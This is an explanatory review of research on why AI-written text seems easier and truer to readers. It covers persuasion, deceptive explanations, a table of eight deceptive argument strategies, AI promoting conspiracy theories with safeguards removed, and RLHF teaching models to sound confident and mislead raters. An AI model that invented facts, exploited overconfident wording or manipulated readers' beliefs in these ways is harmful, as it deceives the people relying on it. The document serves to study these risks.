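The formula doesn't measure grammar, organisation or familiarity. It would give the sentence "Venus takes about 243 Earth days to turn once on its axis" the same grade if the words were in reverse order. A text can therefore score as difficult and still feel easy to read.

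In the third experiment, the researchers matched the AI and human messages for objective reading ease, and the AI messages still seemed easier and truer. Because the AI messages had been harder to read, this step mainly rules out the explanation that their long words and sentences made them sound learned. It leaves open whether GPT-4o's arguments were better. A model may produce the arguments that people most expect to hear for a position, and familiar ideas tend to seem truer whatever the wording. The fourth experiment therefore matched the arguments as well, and the result held.

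Even so, two writers can make the same argument differently. If both say that a city should ban cars because traffic pollutes the air, one might mention children with asthma while the other says only that fumes are bad for everyone. They can also differ in spelling, order and length. The abstract doesn't mention matching any of these.

The choice of human writers matters too. Professional writers might have done as well as GPT-4o, which would suggest that readers believe polished prose, whoever writes it. The AI text is also sometimes the easier one to read. PsyPost's *Generative AI simplifies science communication, boosts public trust in scientists* describes a study in which AI summaries of science seemed simpler and clearer than human-written ones. Readers rated the writers of the AI summaries as more credible but slightly less intelligent.

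The preprint's explanation is that readers constantly guess how a text will continue, and a language model writes by predicting likely continuations, so its prose may match their guesses unusually well. Processing fluency, the felt ease of reading, would then depend more on how predictable the words are than on how long they are. Researchers could test this by comparing a predictable and a less predictable wording of the same message. Alternatively, readers may have called a message easy to read because they already found it convincing.

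### True and false tweets

Spitale, Biller-Andorno and Germani (2023), in *AI model GPT-3 (dis)informs us better than humans*, tested whether readers can tell true AI text from false, which ratings of persuasive messages do not show. They asked GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, for true and false tweets on subjects such as vaccines, climate change and homeopathy for cancer. They also collected tweets by people on the same subjects, which gave them 55 tweets of each type. The 697 participants judged whether tweets were true and whether a person or an AI had written them.

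Participants recognised 92% of the false tweets by people and 89% of the false tweets by GPT-3. The difference is small, though chance is an unlikely explanation (p = .003). For true tweets, GPT-3's advantage was four times as large. Discernment (d') and response bias (c) can be calculated from the average scores:

| Author | True tweets called true | False tweets called true | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
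| Twitter users | 72% | 8% | 1.99 | +0.41 |
| GPT-3 | 84% | 11% | 2.22 | +0.12 |

Participants leaned towards disbelief whether a tweet was written by a person or by GPT-3, but less so with GPT-3. They were also slightly better at telling GPT-3's true tweets from its false ones. Williams, Burke-Moore and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*, cite the result for false tweets as a sign that the AI was better at misinforming people. That is accurate but incomplete, because GPT-3's advantage over human writers in being believed was larger for true tweets than for false ones.

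Guesses about authorship do not explain the difference, because participants thought people had written 63% of the human tweets and 63% of GPT-3's. They judged GPT-3's tweets faster, averaging 21 seconds on its true tweets and 29 seconds on true tweets by people, although the tweets were about equally long. This fits the idea that AI text is easier to process.

The content of GPT-3's tweets may also have been easier to judge. GPT-3 wrote each tweet in response to a request for information or disinformation on a set subject, whereas people on Twitter write for their followers and may leave out context that a stranger needs. Spitale and colleagues also dropped the tweets in which GPT-3 had not done as they asked, which removed 22 of the 102 false tweets they requested but only 2 of the 101 true ones.

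Studies of news do not all agree. Williams and colleagues summarise one study in which readers found AI-written articles at least as credible as human-written ones, and another in which readers found AI-written fake news less accurate than fake news written by people. In *Interrupting the Chain* (2026), readers judged AI-written news correctly 65.8% of the time when it was true and 75.1% of the time when it was fake. They therefore doubted about a third of the true items and believed about a quarter of the fake ones. This shows that AI prose does not make everything seem true, but only a comparison with human-written items could show whether it makes news seem truer.

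### Imitated debate answers

*LLM-impersonated debate contributions are more authentic, relevant and coherent than their original* (Herbold, Trautsch and colleagues, 2026) compares AI imitations with real answers from *Question Time*, a BBC programme on which politicians and other public figures take questions from an audience. The researchers gave GPT-4 Turbo, another OpenAI model, each question and the opening paragraph of the speaker's Wikipedia article, and told it to answer as that person. A representative sample of 948 British adults then rated 520 real answers and their imitations, without knowing that an AI had written any of them.

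In the table, an effect size of 0 means that raters favoured neither kind of answer, and 1 means that every difference in their ratings favoured the imitation.

| Rating | Answers shown separately | Answers shown side by side |
|---|---|---|
| Authenticity | 0.55 | 0.28 |
| Relevance | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| Coherence | 0.84 | 0.87 |

Authenticity here means how likely it is that the speaker really gave the answer, which is different from whether the answer is true. A minister may really have said something false, for example. Participants were wrong about who had made the claims, which can also mislead people, but they did not judge whether the claims were true. In half of the pairs, participants thought that the real and imitated answers differed in content. Herbold and colleagues examined 50 of those pairs and found 13 in which GPT-4 Turbo had taken a different position from the real speaker.

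The imitations also differed in style. They rarely contained phrases such as "I think", and they had more abstract nouns, a more varied vocabulary and more words from the question. Herbold and colleagues conclude that these differences did not influence the ratings, but the experiment can't establish that, because style and content changed together. The differences in style might even have raised the imitations' ratings.

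Some of the AI's advantage had little to do with prose. In 14 of the 50 pairs, only GPT-4 Turbo answered the question, while only the real speaker did in 2. The real answers were also transcripts from a live panel, and few people speak as tidily as a model writes. Some participants made this point after they learned about the imitations.

### Less rhetoric, yet more persuasive to readers

Zhou, Venkatachalam and colleagues (2025), in *Communication Styles and Reader Preferences of LLM and Human Experts*, found less persuasive wording in AI-written fact-checks than in human ones, the opposite of what we would expect if AI prose convinced people through rhetoric. They collected 1,498 articles by professional fact-checkers on false or doubtful claims about COVID-19 and had three language models, including GPT-4, write articles about the same claims. They then used software to score the style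 of each article.

The AI articles expressed less certainty and used persuasive strategies less, including emphasis on impact and appeals to evidence. They also scored worse on readability. Yet when 99 people compared pairs of articles without knowing that an AI had written any of them, about 62% of the 495 responses favoured the AI article for clarity, and similar shares favoured it for completeness and persuasiveness. The comparison did not measure whether people thought the articles were true.

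Participants said they liked the AI articles for getting to the point and for their neutral, professional tone, and some found the human articles "angry" or "accusatory". These comments are evidence against the simplest version of the idea, that AI text is more convincing because it sounds more certain and argues more forcefully. They resemble the preference for technical, precise answers that Yoo, Kang and Oh reported.

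A restrained style can also persuade, however. Participants praised the AI articles for citing reputable sources, but the researchers warn that language models cite sources even when the citations are wrong or the sources do not exist, so readers who do not check get only the impression of evidence. The software may not have detected this kind of appeal, because Zhou and colleagues took its measure of persuasion from earlier work on written requests.

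Readers also saw only some of the human articles that the software analyzed. The full set averaged 765 words, compared with 335 for the AI articles, but readers saw only those of 250 to 350 words. These shorter articles may have differed less from the AI articles in style.

Zhou and colleagues also looked for features that predicted which article people preferred. People were more likely to find an AI article persuasive when it appealed to authority less than the human article did. This may be a chance result, because it was the only one of 26 predictors of persuasiveness to reach significance, and chance alone would produce about one.

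Readers can also call an article persuasive without changing their minds. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies with 17,422 participants in total. Most of the studies measured attitudes or intentions. AI and human persuaders were about equally effective on average, with a difference of 0.02 standard deviations (p = .530), though results varied a lot between studies.

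One of the seven, *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues*, also asked readers about the authors. More than nine in ten readers of each kind of message believed that a human had written it, but those who read AI messages thought the author was better informed. AI prose can therefore make its author seem more knowledgeable without being generally more persuasive.

### Longer explanations

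Chatbots often explain an answer at length, which could make it more believable. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, tested this with OpenAI and Google models' answers to exam-style and trivia questions. In the experiment that varied length, 179 people estimated the probability that each answer was right. Answers came with a long explanation (a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model), a short one (24 to 34 words) or none. The researchers varied how sure the model sounded separately from length.

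Long explanations made people more confident in the answers than short ones did. The Bayes factor was 25, meaning the data were 25 times as likely if length had an effect as if it had none. The evidence that people were more confident with a short explanation than with none was even stronger.

The explanations did not help people tell right answers from wrong ones. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, people scored 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, and the Bayes factor gave moderate evidence of no difference between the two. Longer explanations changed response bias but not discernment, which stayed barely above chance.

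Length affects content as well as style, because a longer explanation gives more reasons. But the reasons were of little use to people who could not check them. One question was what two carts have in common just after they collide and stick together. GPT-3.5 correctly answered that they have the same velocity, but one of its short explanations included the false claim that velocity, rather than momentum, is conserved in collisions. A physicist would notice the mistake and might wrongly doubt the answer, but most other readers would see only that the answer came with a reason.

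Most participants lacked the knowledge to do better than the AI. On the exam-style questions, they chose the same answer as the AI 82% of the time. When they chose differently, they were right 33% of the time and the AI was right 39% of the time.

Length cannot explain every case in which people favoured AI text. GPT-3's tweets were about as long as the human ones, and Herbold and colleagues found no sign that length accounted for their results. Length could still explain the result for the GPT-4o messages.

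### Knowing who wrote the text

Readers can seldom tell that a text was written by an AI unless they are told. In *Can Humans Tell?*, Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) collected 2,318 judgements of news texts from 1,054 people, who could not reliably distinguish human writing from the output of any of the six models tested. Guesses about authorship may also depend on how good a text seems. In *LLM or Human?* (2026), a study of research abstracts, one participant thought an AI-written abstract came from "a well educated researcher", while another blamed an AI for the "unnecessarily complicated phrases" in a human-written one. The researchers could not tell whether believing that a human wrote an abstract led people to rate it highly, or the reverse.

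Assigning labels at random to the same text solves this problem. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) gave 1,601 Americans a message written by GPT-4o in favour of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some participants that an expert AI model had written it and others that a human policy expert had. The rest saw no label.

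On average, the messages raised support for the policy by 9.7 points on a 100-point scale. Support rose 1.0 point less among people who saw the AI label than among those who saw the human label, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 2.9 points less to 0.8 points more, so there may be no difference. Messages with the AI label had almost the same effect as messages with no label. The labels also did not significantly change how accurate people thought the message was. Anderl and colleagues similarly found that brand names did not affect credibility ratings of chatbot and encyclopaedia answers.

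Most participants believed the label they saw, so the result is not simply due to people ignoring it. Of the five characteristics the researchers examined, only age was linked to how people responded to the labels. Older people responded less well to the AI label than to the human one, but this result only just reached significance (p = .044).

*Label Over Logic?* (Nahar, Tripto and colleagues, 2026) found that labels had a large effect on a different judgement, logical accuracy. Each of the 505 participants rated 32 comments on news stories from 1 to 5. Half of the comments contained a fallacy, such as arguing that people in Nepal should go on fearing snakes because the tradition has saved lives. People had written all the comments with AI assistance, but each participant saw one of four labels or none.

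| Label | Logical accuracy of comments with a fallacy | Trust in the commenter |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 3.35 | 3.69 |
| Human with AI assistance | 3.37 | 3.39 |
| AI with human assistance | 2.59 | 3.06 |
| AI | 2.53 | 2.93 |
| None | 2.40 | 2.83 |

Sound comments received similar ratings under every label, averaging 3.84. The gap between sound and fallacious comments was therefore about 1.3 points with the AI label but only 0.5 with the human label. People who thought a human had written a comment, with or without an AI's help, were worse at telling good reasoning from bad.

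The AI label made little difference compared with no label, so participants seem to have been lenient towards humans rather than harsh towards AI. An MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy (2023) research brief reached the same conclusion about quality ratings. People rated AI content above human content when they did not know the source. Telling people the source narrowed the gap, mainly because they then favoured the human work.

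Nahar and colleagues suggest that a human label encourages people to rely on the source and think less about the argument. Participants who saw the two labels that put the human first did finish about three minutes sooner, or roughly six seconds per comment. But a rise of nearly one point on a five-point scale is very large for a one-line label, and other researchers should repeat the experiment before anyone relies on the size of the effect. Logical accuracy also differs from truth, since a bad argument can have a true conclusion.

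The two label experiments may be compatible. Gallegos and colleagues corrected factual errors in their messages and told GPT-4o to argue from evidence and expert opinion, so readers had few obvious faults to overlook. Nahar and colleagues found no effect of labels on sound comments either. Labels may matter mainly when a text has flaws that a trusting reader would overlook. The labels themselves also differed, since Gallegos and colleagues described both the AI and the human as experts. Showing sound and flawed versions of the same policy message under both kinds of label would separate these explanations.

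An AI label can even make people more willing to listen. Stanford (2025) describes research in which people were more open to policy views they opposed when they thought the views came from an AI. They assumed that an AI isn't trying to persuade them, is less biased and can draw on more information. Being open to a view is much weaker than judging it true, but readers have to consider an opposing argument before it can affect them.

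## When an AI argues for a falsehood, do the words or the evidence persuade?

Suppose a chatbot writes, "Venus turns once in about 200 Earth days, so its day is definitely shorter than its 225-day year." The logic is sound, and the conclusion is false only because the first number is wrong. A reader might believe it because of the number, the word "definitely", or the fact that an AI gave the answer. Several large experiments help separate these influences, though some measure belief in facts and others measure opinions.

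### Wrong verdicts with and without reasons

In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) asked 589 Americans to rate 20 news headlines each, from 1 ("definitely false") to 5 ("definitely true"). After rating each headline, participants saw an AI's verdict on it and could revise their rating. Some participants saw only "This is true" or "This is false", while others also saw an explanation written by GPT-3. Some of the verdicts were wrong.

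Adding up the coefficients in the researchers' regression gives the average rating in each situation:

| What the AI provided | True headlines | False headlines | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right verdict | 3.62 | 1.68 | 1.94 |
| Right verdict with explanation | 3.77 | 1.61 | 2.16 |
| Wrong verdict | 2.61 | 2.39 | 0.22 |
| Wrong verdict with explanation | 2.36 | 2.64 | −0.28 |

Compared with a bare wrong verdict, a deceptive explanation raised belief in false headlines by about 0.25 points more and lowered belief in true ones by about 0.25 points more. This was enough to make participants rate the false headlines as truer than the true ones. The coefficients for this extra effect are 0.32 for false headlines (p = .009) and a further −0.72 for true ones (p = .0001). They are larger than 0.25 because they are interaction terms, which have to be combined with other coefficients to give the change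 in belief.

However, most of the misleading effect came from the bare verdict, which contained no evidence and hardly any style. Compared with a right verdict, a wrong one raised ratings of false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered ratings of true ones by 1.01. Bare wrong verdicts also misled people more easily if they trusted AI more. A separate group of 610 people rated trivia statements, and there wrong verdicts had even larger effects, while explanations added nothing measurable. Much of the influence in this experiment therefore came from deference to the AI.

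Deceptive explanations also changed ratings by 0.3 to 0.4 points more than honest ones. Danry and colleagues suggest that falsehoods may be more novel or emotional. A simpler possible reason is that honest feedback often confirmed what people already thought, which left less to change. The two kinds of explanation did not differ significantly in length, sentiment, reading level or subjectivity, so those features of style probably don't account for the result.

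People believed false headlines about 0.23 points less when the AI's deceptive explanation was logically invalid (the interaction term is −0.35, p = .02). An explanation is logically invalid if its reasons could be true without supporting its conclusion, as in "Venus's day is shorter than its year because Venus is hotter than Mercury." Invalid logic made almost no difference when the AI argued against a true headline, so only the false headlines provide evidence that readers penalise bad reasoning, and that evidence isn't especially strong.

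### Eight kinds of deceptive argument

Yeo, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Persuade Humans with Deception?*, compared different ways of misleading people. They measured attitude change, so their results show which arguments shifted opinions, not which false statements people came to believe. From 3,360 arguments by four families of language models, they identified eight strategies:

| Appeal to | Strategy | How it misleads |
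|---|---|---|
| Reasons | Information manipulation | Invents facts or selects them misleadingly |
| Reasons | Uncertainty exploitation | Keeps a claim vague and leaves others to disprove it |
| Reasons | Logical fallacies | Draws a conclusion that the premises don't support |
| Reasons | Topic manipulation | Changes the subject, for instance by attacking opponents |
| Emotion | Emotional manipulation | Uses strong feelings to bypass judgement |
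| Emotion | Appeal to social norms | Treats popularity or tradition as proof |
| Emotion | Manipulative framing | Uses loaded words and metaphors |
| Authority | Authority misuse | Invents or misapplies the support of experts |

Each of the 602 participants read ten arguments, half supporting their existing view and half opposing it. Eight groups of about 60 people each read arguments that used a single strategy, a ninth read arguments that combined several, and a tenth read purely factual arguments. Many people have no firm view on the topics, which included lab-grown meat and drone registration. Participants rated their agreement from 1 to 7 before and after each argument.

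Four strategies worked significantly better when the AI argued against a reader's view than when it argued for it. The table shows how often readers' opinions moved toward the AI's position.

| Strategy | Argument supported the reader's view | Argument opposed the reader's view |
|---|---|---|
| Information manipulation | 35.2% | 69.7% |
| Uncertainty exploitation | 28.2% | 57.3% |
| Authority misuse | 27.0% | 39.7% |
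| Topic manipulation | 27.3% | 39.0% |

Part of the difference between the columns comes from the scale, because someone who starts at 6 out of 7 can move up by only one point but down by five. The scale doesn't explain why some strategies did better than others. When the arguments opposed readers' prior views, only information manipulation and uncertainty exploitation shifted opinions significantly more than the factual arguments did.

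Invented facts have an advantage over real ones because a writer can make them as striking as the argument needs. Readers also haven't seen them before, so they have no reply ready. Exploiting uncertainty moves the argument to long-term or large-scale risks that nobody can yet check, and a reader who can't rule them out may decide to play safe. One participant's explanation was that "no one knows the future". Both strategies had less effect on people who already knew the topic well.

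Yeo and colleagues also asked ten people to think aloud as they read. Some accepted the overall story while distrusting its details. One thought a statistic was "too absurdly high" but found the situation plausible without the numbers. Another doubted the figures in an argument about banning petrol cars, yet moved from strong opposition to neutral. Ten people are too few to show how common this is, but their responses suggest that an invented figure can help persuade readers even when they don't believe it.

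The strategies closest to pure wording, such as loaded language and emotional appeals, did not significantly outperform honest facts. The researchers point out that these strategies may need more than a single message to take effect. The arguments differed in content as well as style, and one model, Claude Sonnet 4, wrote them all.

Knowledge protected people in this study, but in the headline experiment, people who called themselves knowledgeable believed false headlines slightly more after a deceptive explanation. The results may conflict because of when people were asked about their knowledge. Yeo and colleagues asked before people read the argument, whereas Danry and colleagues asked after the AI's feedback, when a plausible explanation could have made people feel better informed.

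### Facts against rhetorical technique

The largest comparison of evidence and technique concerns political opinions. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults talk to one of 19 language models about political issues. The models argued for a set position, and the researchers measured attitudes on a 100-point scale.

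The researchers randomly assigned each conversation one of eight instructions. The basic one told the model only to be as persuasive as it could, and it shifted opinions by 8.3 points. An instruction to provide facts and evidence shifted them by 10.6 points, the most of the eight. Moral reframing (making a case in terms of the listener's own values) and deep canvassing (relying on sympathetic listening and shared experience) did worse than the basic instruction, although both have a good reputation among campaigners.

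The researchers then counted the fact-checkable claims in each conversation. Instructions that produced more of these claims also produced more persuasion, with about 0.3 points of attitude change per additional claim. The average correlation between the two was 0.76, but its 95% interval runs from 0.05 to 0.99, so its strength is very uncertain. The researchers also did not vary the number of claims on its own, and a model told to give evidence may also become more formal or more assertive.

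More persuasive models and instructions also tended to produce less accurate claims. When a March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, it made more than 25 claims per conversation, and 62% of its claims were accurate. Under other instructions, it made fewer than 10, and 78% were accurate. On these figures, the instruction to use facts roughly doubled the number of accurate claims and more than quadrupled the number of inaccurate ones.

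The inaccuracy may be a by-product of this approach rather than the reason it works. After controlling for the total number of claims, Hackenburg and colleagues found no evidence that a larger number of inaccurate claims made a conversation more persuasive. Telling one model to fabricate information didn't make it more persuasive either. But that instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points, so the test was too weak to show that fabrication doesn't help persuade people.

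A later comparison with skilled humans also suggests that the quantity of information matters. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), AI models shifted political attitudes by 4.6 points more than elite competitive debaters did. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write replies averaging 54 words, while the AI produced 294 words almost at once. After the researchers coached the debaters, an AI still led them by 4.1 points, but its lead fell to zero when it was limited to human speed and length.

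If the AI's advantage came from better phrasing, some of it should have remained in short messages. But the limits took away length and speed as well as facts, and Steyvers and colleagues found that longer explanations can make people more confident in an answer without helping them judge whether it is correct.

After coaching, the debaters used 54% more checkable claims but were not significantly more persuasive. This doesn't show that facts are unimportant, because the increase was only about 1.6 claims per conversation. At 0.3 points per claim, it should have added about half a point, well within the margin of error around the observed one-point gain.

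### What happens when the facts are removed

In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) varied an AI's evidence and manner more directly. Earlier work had shown that conversations with an AI can reduce belief in conspiracy theories. To find out why, the researchers recruited people who believed a conspiracy theory, had an AI argue against it, and changed one feature of the conversation at a time. Before and after the conversation, participants rated from 0 to 100 how likely their theory was to be true.

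Most changes made little difference. The AI still reduced belief when the researchers told participants that it would try to change their minds, presented the exchange as a debate, instructed the AI to inform and not persuade, or roughly halved the length of its replies. Only telling the AI to persuade without evidence or reasoning substantially weakened the effect. That version still told people that their theory was false, so contradiction by an AI was not enough to produce the full effect.

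This is the best evidence that facts matter more than style, but it doesn't show that style is irrelevant. The researchers calculated that comparing groups of about 150 with a baseline group of 350 would give them an 80% chance of detecting a change that halved the effect. Most of the groups were slightly smaller than 150. The researchers could easily have missed a feature of style that accounted for a fifth of the persuasion.

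A single message tailored to the participant's reasons also worked about as well as a conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues, by contrast, found that GPT-4o shifted political attitudes 41% more in conversation than through a 200-word message. Tailoring may explain the difference, since a conversation has less to add when the message already addresses the person's reasons.

The speaker's identity doesn't seem essential either. In *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, a preregistered experiment with 955 participants, conversations with an AI reduced these beliefs even when people thought they were talking to a person.

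In all these conversations, the AI argued against conspiracy theories, most of which are false. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested whether evidence is as persuasive when an AI argues for a falsehood. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and the researchers randomly assigned an AI to argue for or against it. About nine in ten of the theories were false, according to fact-checking.

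| AI used | Rise in belief when it argued for the theory | Fall in belief when it argued against | Share of its claims for the theory that were false |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with safeguards removed | 13.6 points | 12.1 points | 26.5% |
| Standard GPT-4o | 11.9 points | 12.9 points | 22.8% |
| Standard GPT-4o told to use only accurate arguments | 4.6 points | 11.0 points | 5.9% |

Without the instruction to be accurate, the AI was about as good at spreading conspiracy theories as at debunking them. When its safeguards were removed, people rated its arguments for a theory as stronger than its arguments against one (4.11 versus 3.84 out of 5), and the arguments for a theory contained more that was new to them. But debunking produced more very large changes of mind, shifting belief by 40 points or more in 16% of people, compared with 7% for promotion.

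Telling the AI to be accurate cut the rise in belief by roughly two-thirds but barely changed the effect of debunking. The AI made about as many substantive checkable claims per conversation in all three experiments (12.9, 12.6 and 12.0), so the smaller rise was not simply due to less information. Instead, the AI could no longer invent support for its case. The experiment did not rule out that the instruction also made the AI sound less certain when it argued for a theory.

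These results seem to conflict with the finding that inaccurate claims gave no extra help in political conversations. The topics may explain the difference. Policy questions usually have true facts on both sides, so a model can argue well without making false claims. The facts mostly count against a false conspiracy theory, so a model that has to promote one needs false claims much more.

### Confident words in a quiz

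The main evidence on the other side comes from a quiz experiment in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025), a revised version of a study first led by Schoenegger. Participants earned money for answering ten two-option questions correctly. During the quiz, either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or another person tried to persuade them to choose a particular answer, which was right for some questions and wrong for others. The human persuaders earned money for succeeding.

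Treating the persuader's answer as a claim that the quiz taker accepts or rejects makes it possible to calculate discernment (d') and response bias (c) from the averages:

| Persuader | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 88.6% | 45.7% | 1.31 | −0.55 |
| Human | 85.1% | 35.4% | 1.42 | −0.33 |

Claude mainly made people more willing to accept whatever it argued for, and its advantage over humans was larger when it argued for a wrong answer. Even so, more than half of its wrong answers failed to convince people.

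To find out why Claude did better, the researchers compared its wording with the human persuaders'. Claude used more words of extreme confidence, such as "absolutely" and "completely", and people were more likely to follow persuaders who used more of them. Of the five text features the researchers analyzed, the use of these words was the only one that significantly helped to explain Claude's lead. Claude also hedged less than the humans, but hedging didn't predict whether people followed the advice.

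The case for confident wording is weaker than this suggests. Words of extreme confidence accounted for about 1.4 points of Claude's 7.9-point lead. The estimate for message length was larger, at 4.8 points, but not statistically significant. Claude wrote about 70 words per question and humans wrote 14, so Claude had far more room to give reasons. None of the five features measured how good those reasons were. In a second experiment, DeepSeek v3 used extreme words even more often than Claude but was less persuasive overall.

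The researchers also didn't assign the confident words at random, so a persuader may have written "definitely" mostly when it had a good argument. Experiments that directly vary confidence suggest that confident wording can stop readers from noticing errors, but it doesn't necessarily make them agree much more.

Claude's lead over the human persuaders also shrank during the quiz. It started at about 13 points and fell by about one point per question, which would leave it at about 4 points by the tenth. The decline was clear when Claude argued for wrong answers (1.6 points per question) but small and not significant when it argued for right ones. Human persuaders showed no decline.

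People seem to have grown more resistant to Claude's wrong answers because they noticed some of its errors and trusted it less. If they had simply tired of its style, they should have grown more resistant to its right answers too. After someone had stayed at least 80% confident of the correct answer while Claude argued against it, their overall rate of following Claude fell from 72.6% to 60.5%. The same experience with a human persuader made almost no difference. This analysis was exploratory, and many people could recognise wrong answers to the questions used. With harder questions, people would have fewer chances to learn that the AI was unreliable.

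### When evidence works like style

An invented statistic is hard to classify as either style or content. "Venus turns once in 203.4 Earth days" is content, because it makes a claim that is either true or false and would settle the question if true. But a reader who can't check the number can judge it only by how it looks. To that reader, the decimal place suggests that somebody measured it, so the figure works as a cue of authority, much as a professional title does.

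The experiments suggesting that evidence persuades more than wording show that people respond to claims presented as facts. But counting a text's checkable claims partly measures how much the text looks like evidence.

But authority can't be the whole explanation. In Yeo and colleagues' experiment, invented experts changed far fewer minds than invented facts, and some readers were persuaded by an argument even though they didn't believe its numbers. Those readers seem to have judged the content, though poorly, by whether the story made sense.

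Readers can tell from the text alone whether a reason is relevant to the conclusion, which may be why faulty logic weakened some of the deceptive explanations that Danry and colleagues tested. But they usually need outside knowledge to tell whether the reason is true. When a language model reasons well from a false figure, most readers can therefore check only the reasoning, which is sound.

An experiment could measure how much of a statistic's influence comes from its mere presence by giving people the same argument with a real figure, an invented one or none. If people who know nothing about the subject found both figures equally convincing, and more convincing than no figure, they would be treating the presence of a number as a cue to believe the argument. Experts should be convinced only by the real figure.

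## Why do language models write in a confident style?

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. Developers then adjust how it answers, partly by training it on people's choices between answers. If people choose the more confident of two equally accurate answers, the model can learn to sound surer without becoming more accurate.

### From people's choices to a model's style

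The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which has three steps:

1. People compare two answers to the same question and choose the better one.
2. Developers use these choices to train a reward model, a second model that predicts which answers people will prefer and gives each one a score.
3. The language model writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely.

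Developers can then collect comparisons of the new model's answers and repeat the process. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) point out in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* that developers want correct answers but collect human approval, then train on a reward model's predictions of that approval. The reward model therefore learns the raters' mistakes.

Suppose raters compare the plain answer about Venus with one that gives the same figures but begins "I think so" and says that Venus "seems to" take that long. The answers are equally accurate, but raters choose the plain one 60% of the time because it sounds more confident. Reward models commonly use the Bradley–Terry formula, which turns the scores a and b of two answers into a preference:

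chance that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b))

If raters choose a confident answer over a less confident one 60% of the time, the reward model has to score the confident answer higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, to predict that rate. A language model trained only to maximise this score would then always write the confident answer, even though raters chose the other one 40% of the time.

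Developers usually add a penalty for drifting too far from the original model, but a mild preference among raters can still lead the model to write confidently almost every time. In theory, training with this penalty multiplies the odds of the confident version by 1.5^(1/β), where β is the strength of the penalty. If the original model wrote both versions equally often, the trained model would write the confident one 60% of the time when β is 1, 88% when β is 0.2 and 98% when β is 0.1.

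Accuracy also affects the scores, but only to the extent that raters can detect it. A model learns to hedge in the right places only if raters prefer hedged wrong answers to confident wrong ones, and they have little reason to do so unless they notice the errors. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo's crowdworkers missed most factual errors, especially in assertive answers. In *Style Over Substance* (2025), evaluators rated answers with factual errors above answers that were too short or contained grammatical errors.

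### Evidence from the models of 2023

*Relying on the Unreliable* tested nine GPT, LLaMA-2 and Claude models on 284 multiple-choice questions. With an ordinary prompt, only 5% of answers expressed any certainty or doubt. When prompts asked the models to explain their reasoning, indicate their confidence, or both, 20% of answers expressed certainty and 14% expressed doubt. Answers expressing certainty were wrong 47% of the time, and those expressing doubt were wrong 68% of the time, so the wording gave some indication of accuracy but was far too confident.

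The researchers then compared models from different stages of training. Models that had not been through RLHF used more hedges than expressions of certainty, while the RLHF versions did the opposite. This suggests that RLHF is a cause, though the versions may have differed in other ways.

An open-source reward model gave plain statements an average score of 4.03, expressions of certainty 0.82 and hedges −1.86. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the gap between plain statements and hedges would mean that people prefer the plain statement 99.7% of the time. But in the datasets used to train that reward model, human raters chose hedged texts only about 9% less often than plain ones. The test may have exaggerated the gap, because it used openings such as "I think it's" with no answer after them. Even so, the results suggest that a reward model can magnify a modest human bias against hedging before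 the language model learns from it.

Raters also chose plain texts slightly more often than texts with emphatic phrases such as "I'm certain". The preference data therefore explain the lack of hedges in models' writing better than they explain the use of phrases like "without question". A model can sound sure just by leaving out hedges, since people relied on plain statements nearly 90% of the time.

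A further experiment measured whether people relied on an AI's answers over 50 quiz questions. For one group, the AI sounded certain in five wrong answers among the first 20, and for another, it hedged five right answers. On questions where its wording matched its accuracy, the first group made the right choice 86% of the time and the second 98%. Confident errors seemed to do more lasting damage than unnecessary hedging, but each group had only 25 people, and the researchers excluded the worst-performing fifth of participants.

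### Votes in public rankings

LMArena, formerly Chatbot Arena, is a website where people put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs* (Caoui, 2025), a preliminary draft, analysed votes from 2024 and 2025, using a language model to classify answers as assertive, tentative or neutral. Its estimates imply that a tentative answer would beat an otherwise similar neutral one about 45% of the time, and an assertive answer about 49% of the time. As in the older datasets, people disliked hedges but did not favour emphasis. People may not have voted for the answer they thought was true, and some tentative answers may have been less useful.

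The share of assertive answers rose from 42% in mid-2024 to 48% in mid-2025. The votes don't explain the rise, because neutral answers did best. A change in what people asked may explain some of it. Requests for practical guidance rose from 10% to 19% of the English conversations, and Caoui counted directions such as "You should do X" as assertive.

LMArena turns the votes into a ranking of models, again with the Bradley–Terry formula. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added a term for style:

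chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b + g × s))

Here a and b are the strengths of the two models, s is a difference in style between their answers, and g is how much that difference sways voters. For length, s depends on the difference in length divided by the combined length, so 20 extra words matter more when the answers are short. The estimates of a and b show how the models would compare if their answers had the same style.

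Length had a far larger effect than headings, bold text or lists. After the adjustment, GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* extended the method to emojis and positive or negative sentiment. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a rival ranking that adjusts for length, formatting and loading time.

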